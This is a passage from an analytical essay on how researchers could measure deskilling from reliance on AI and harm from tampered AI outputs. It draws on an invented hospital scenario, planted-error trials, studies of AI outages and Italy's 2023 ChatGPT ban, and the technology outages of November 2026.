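A hospital with dependent staff and a tampered AI misses 75 more diagnoses than one with neither problem. Tampering alone would add 15, and dependence alone would add 4. The other 56 are missed only when a false "all clear" reaches a doctor too out of practice to doubt it.

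Preventing the tampering would save 71 diagnoses (95 − 24), and restoring practice would save 60 (95 − 35). These add up to 131, more than the 75 that could be saved in total, because either remedy alone would save the same 56. So the hospital could truthfully blame 71 misses on the attacker, and the software company could truthfully blame 60 on the hospital's training. A judge could split the 56 equally, attributing 43 misses to tampering and 32 to dependence, but that split would be a convention rather than a finding about what happened.

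Tampering looks like the bigger problem during an attack, but dependence leads to 4 missed diagnoses per 1,000 even when there is no attack. If attackers altered the AI's verdicts for 1% of patients, preventing the tampering would prevent 0.7 missed diagnoses per 1,000 over the year, while restoring practice would prevent 4.6. Stopping the tampering would prevent more than restoring practice only if attackers reached over a quarter of patients.

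This conclusion depends heavily on the 4 extra misses by dependent staff with a sound AI. If they did just as well as practised staff, preventing tampering would always save more. The 4 is also the hardest number to measure. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 20 and 24 misses, researchers would need about 21,000 patients in each group, compared with about 260 for the difference between 35 and 95.

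### Taking the AI away, or making it wrong

A hospital could have doctors work without AI on randomly chosen days, which would give them practice and show whether their skills were slipping. To find out how much any loss of skill matters when the AI fails, the hospital could have doctors read old scans with known diagnoses, using software deliberately set to give the wrong diagnosis on some of them. This would put no patient at risk. A few hundred scans might be enough, though the hospital would need more if each doctor read many of them.

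Doctors who know they are taking a test will probably look harder than usual. The hospital could instead slip altered verdicts into ordinary work and have a second doctor correct any mistakes before patients hear the result. Airports test baggage screeners in much the same way, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags.

Detecting harm that builds up over years requires longer trials. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno write that systematic research on how repeated delegation affects people's capacity to deliberate for themselves is "almost entirely absent". Keeping a comparison group off AI for years is unrealistic, but researchers could vary how much people practise without it. A hospital might randomly assign half its trainees to work one day a week without AI, then give all trainees the same unaided test each year. Both groups would get the new models that arrive during the trial.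 The trial would measure whether practice protects people, which is what employers most need to know, but not the effect of AI compared with no AI.

Testing people every week for a month without AI would help show what kind of loss they had suffered. If they recovered within days, they had probably just stopped paying attention. Slower recovery would suggest that their skill was rusty. A beginner who stayed far behind colleagues trained without AI had probably never learned the skill. This test could have shown which kind of loss, if any, the Polish endoscopists had suffered.

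Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten heavy users in South Korea to go without AI chatbots for four working days in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*. The participants put off tasks, underestimated how long work would take and accepted lower standards. One graduate student stopped polishing her emails in English. The researchers see these problems as signs that people had arranged their work around AI, not that they had lost skill. But all ten participants said that using AI had got in the way of learning, and one junior developer called himself "a developer who can't even catch a bug". The researchers didn't test the participants' skills, so the study can't settle which interpretation is right.

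### Outages as accidental experiments

AI services sometimes fail without warning, which takes the tool away from all its users at once, including people who would never volunteer for a study. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a registry of 5,868 outages at 30 AI providers and compared it with public records of automated trading on Ethereum, a shared digital ledger. On the day of an eight-hour outage, the number of traders releasing new trading programs fell to about two-thirds of its usual level. It was just as low two days later and rebounded on the third day. Programs already running mostly kept trading as usual.

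This is good evidence that the traders use AI to write their programs, but not that they have forgotten how to write them. Even a skilled programmer has good reason to wait if she expects the AI back by evening, so short outages may measure patience more than ability.

*The Economics of Generative AI*, from the National Bureau of Economic Research in the United States, describes customer-support workers whose AI suggested replies based on those of skilled colleagues. During unexpected outages, workers couldn't wait for the AI to return because customers were already asking them questions. Those who had been using it still outperformed those who had never had it. This is evidence against the idea that AI help always deskills people, and it fits the trial in which people learned from seeing a finished cover letter. However, remembering good answers to common questions is easier than working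 out an answer to a new one, and the outages don't show whether the workers had got better or worse at answering new questions.

Economists have also used ChatGPT outages to study investors. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, concluded that many investors let ChatGPT influence their trades, and that this made share prices more informative in the long run. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He) uses 21 outages during US trading hours and reports early evidence that AI makes small investors herd, or trade in the same direction. Both effects could be real, but they concern what people do with AI. An investor who trades less during an outage may still judge companies as well as before.

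Outages are so common that an accident coinciding with one is weak evidence of a link between them. Wu counted 709 outages lasting between an hour and a day at 17 model developers over 650 days, or more than one a day. Almost any accident at a hospital or an airline will happen around the time of an AI outage somewhere.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

A national ban lasts longer than most outages. On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and access returned about four weeks later. Researchers have reached conflicting conclusions about how the ban affected programmers.

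*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compared Italian users of the code-sharing site GitHub with users in Austria, France and Spain. In the first two working days of Italy's ChatGPT ban, less experienced Italians were about 10% more likely to produce something. Experienced developers got slightly less done on routine tasks such as debugging. An earlier version of the paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), used a smaller sample of professional developers and reported that their output, measured by how often they released software, fell by about half for two days before recovering. Their total activity didn't systematically change.

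Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal for four months around Italy's ChatGPT ban. They estimate that losing access cut output by 6.4%, and that output fell most among less experienced developers. Kreitmeir and Raschky found nearly the opposite for that group.

The length of the studies may explain some of the disagreement. Kreitmeir and Raschky looked at only four working days after the ban, just before Easter. A beginner who stops fixing ChatGPT's faulty code might get more done that week but less over a month, once she meets problems she can't solve alone. Developers could also get around the ban with software that disguised their location, and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot was still available. So the ban probably had a smaller effect than losing all AI would. But in *The impact of generative AI on information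 processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues ran AI-text detection on the work of Italian financial analysts and found that they still used less AI during the ban. The analysts also issued fewer forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies.

Even if the researchers agreed, these results would be weak evidence about dependence. The researchers compared the ban with the weeks just before it, when developers already had ChatGPT. That is like comparing the translator's day without AI with the 16 pages she translated with it. ChatGPT had also been public for only four months, which left little time for skills to fade. Bonabi and colleagues report that "skill acquisition" fell by 8.4%, but they measured it by developers' use of new programming languages, and someone can have ChatGPT write a program in a new language without learning any of it.

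A ban or a long outage would be more informative now than earlier, because many people have relied on AI for years. Researchers would still need records of how well the same people worked before they had AI, and employers should keep such records while they can.

### The outages of November 2026

The cause of a failure can be hard to find even when we know exactly when it began. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes a week in which several large organisations had technical problems. Microsoft's email and office software failed on 11 November. Two days later, a network fault led the US Federal Aviation Administration to stop flights nationwide for more than four hours. JPMorgan Chase had problems on the 16th, and Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency on the 17th. The government and the companies said there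 was no evidence that the failures were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft also ruled out AI as the cause of its outage.

The explanation for the grounded flights kept changing. The day after, the transportation secretary blamed a router that failed during routine maintenance, as Boggs reported in *What caused the FAA ground stop?* (2026). On 30 November the FAA's contractor, L3Harris, said that two types of router were incompatible and that recently switching one circuit from copper to fibre had made the problem worse (Hanson, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, 2026). The next day the head of the FAA told Congress that a technician had forced through the installation of a router on a flawed fibre line, according to MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026). President Trump had blamed an "ancient"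 air traffic control system.

These explanations could all be partly true. L3Harris says it has done similar upgrades at thousands of sites without disrupting air traffic, so a new router doesn't normally stop flights. As in the invented hospital, the damage seems to have come from a combination of faults that might have done little harm separately. People also had reasons to favour different causes. The contractor blamed the equipment, and the president blamed the old system while his administration was asking Congress for money to replace it.

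AI played an indirect part in the NSA's outage. The director of national intelligence said some systems had failed to restart after security patches for PHP, a programming language that many websites use. AI had helped find the flaws the patches were meant to fix. But no one has reported an attack on the NSA's network, and there is no sign that its staff had trusted an AI's answer too readily. The outage therefore fits neither hypothesis. It may even have been a side effect of preventing direct security harm, since hackers could have used the flaws.

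The news that month also included a real attack, a breach of an unclassified CIA system, which an anonymous source described to the Associated Press. Hackers were therefore responsible for some of the incidents reported that month, but not all of them.

A long outage is evidence of lost skill only if engineers in better practice would have prevented it or fixed it sooner. Because many engineers now use AI, people worried about dependence could be tempted to count some of these failures as evidence of it too, without showing that better practice would have helped.

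### Asking whether staff could have caught it

Investigators could check this after any serious failure. Kasneci and Kasneci want AI systems to record every action they take, along with the evidence they used, how uncertain they were and which rule allowed the action. Such records would help show whether an AI had made a mistake or had followed an attacker's instructions, but not whether a competent person should have noticed.

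To tell whether dependence contributed to the harm, investigators need to know what the staff could see, how long they had to decide and when they last did the job without AI. They could then give the same information to a dozen colleagues, some of whom regularly practise without AI. They should hide the case among ordinary ones, because people find faults more easily when they know there is one to find. If both groups missed the fault, dependence probably wasn't to blame. If mainly the unpractised group missed it, dependence had made the damage worse, whoever caused the fault.

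A sample of a dozen people can reveal only a large difference, but investigators could combine results from many incidents. Investigators already make this kind of judgement in aviation, as they did after the 2013 crash at San Francisco.

### Results that would count against each view

Someone who predicts slow harm can always say it hasn't arrived yet. To make the prediction testable, she should say beforehand how far unaided performance will fall, in which job and by when. Suppose she predicts that after three years, trainees who use AI every day will be clearly worse at reading scans alone than trainees with regular practice. She would be wrong if they did as well as the other group, both on unaided tests and at spotting planted errors. If they did worse but caught up within a week, the harm would be real but minor in most jobs. It would still matter to pilots, who need their skills immediately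 in an emergency.

The claim about shared knowledge needs separate evidence, because programmers could keep all their skills and still stop answering one another's questions in public. A central test for Kallel and El Louadi is what people do with the time AI saves them. The prediction of total collapse also depends on how elastic effort is.

AI-assisted thefts and break-ins are on record, so direct security harm exists. But evidence could undermine the claim that AI makes attacks much more damaging. If criminals used far more AI over the next few years and total losses from cyberattacks didn't grow, AI would probably be replacing older methods of attack, or defenders would be keeping up. In a single case, such as the hospital with more missed cancers, the security explanation would look weak if missed cancers rose just as much at similar hospitals whose software nobody had tampered with.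 Finding no sign of an intruder would be weaker evidence against it, because skilled intruders cover their tracks.

A few years without a catastrophe would also prove little. If the experts who gave weapons and cyberattacks a 21% chance of causing one by 2030 are right, there is a 79% chance that none will happen, compared with 95% if the true chance is only 5%. A quiet period should therefore lower the odds of the experts' estimate relative to the 5% estimate by only about a sixth. Researchers can learn more from smaller, more frequent events, for example by counting how often AI agents break into real systems and how often defenders stop them.

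The idea that the two harms make each other worse is easier to test. If it is true, dependent staff should fall much further behind practised staff when the AI is wrong than when it is right. In the invented hospital, the gap is 60 diagnoses per 1,000 with a tampered AI and 4 with a sound one. If real hospitals planted errors and found about the same gap with and without them, they could measure the two harms separately and add them up.
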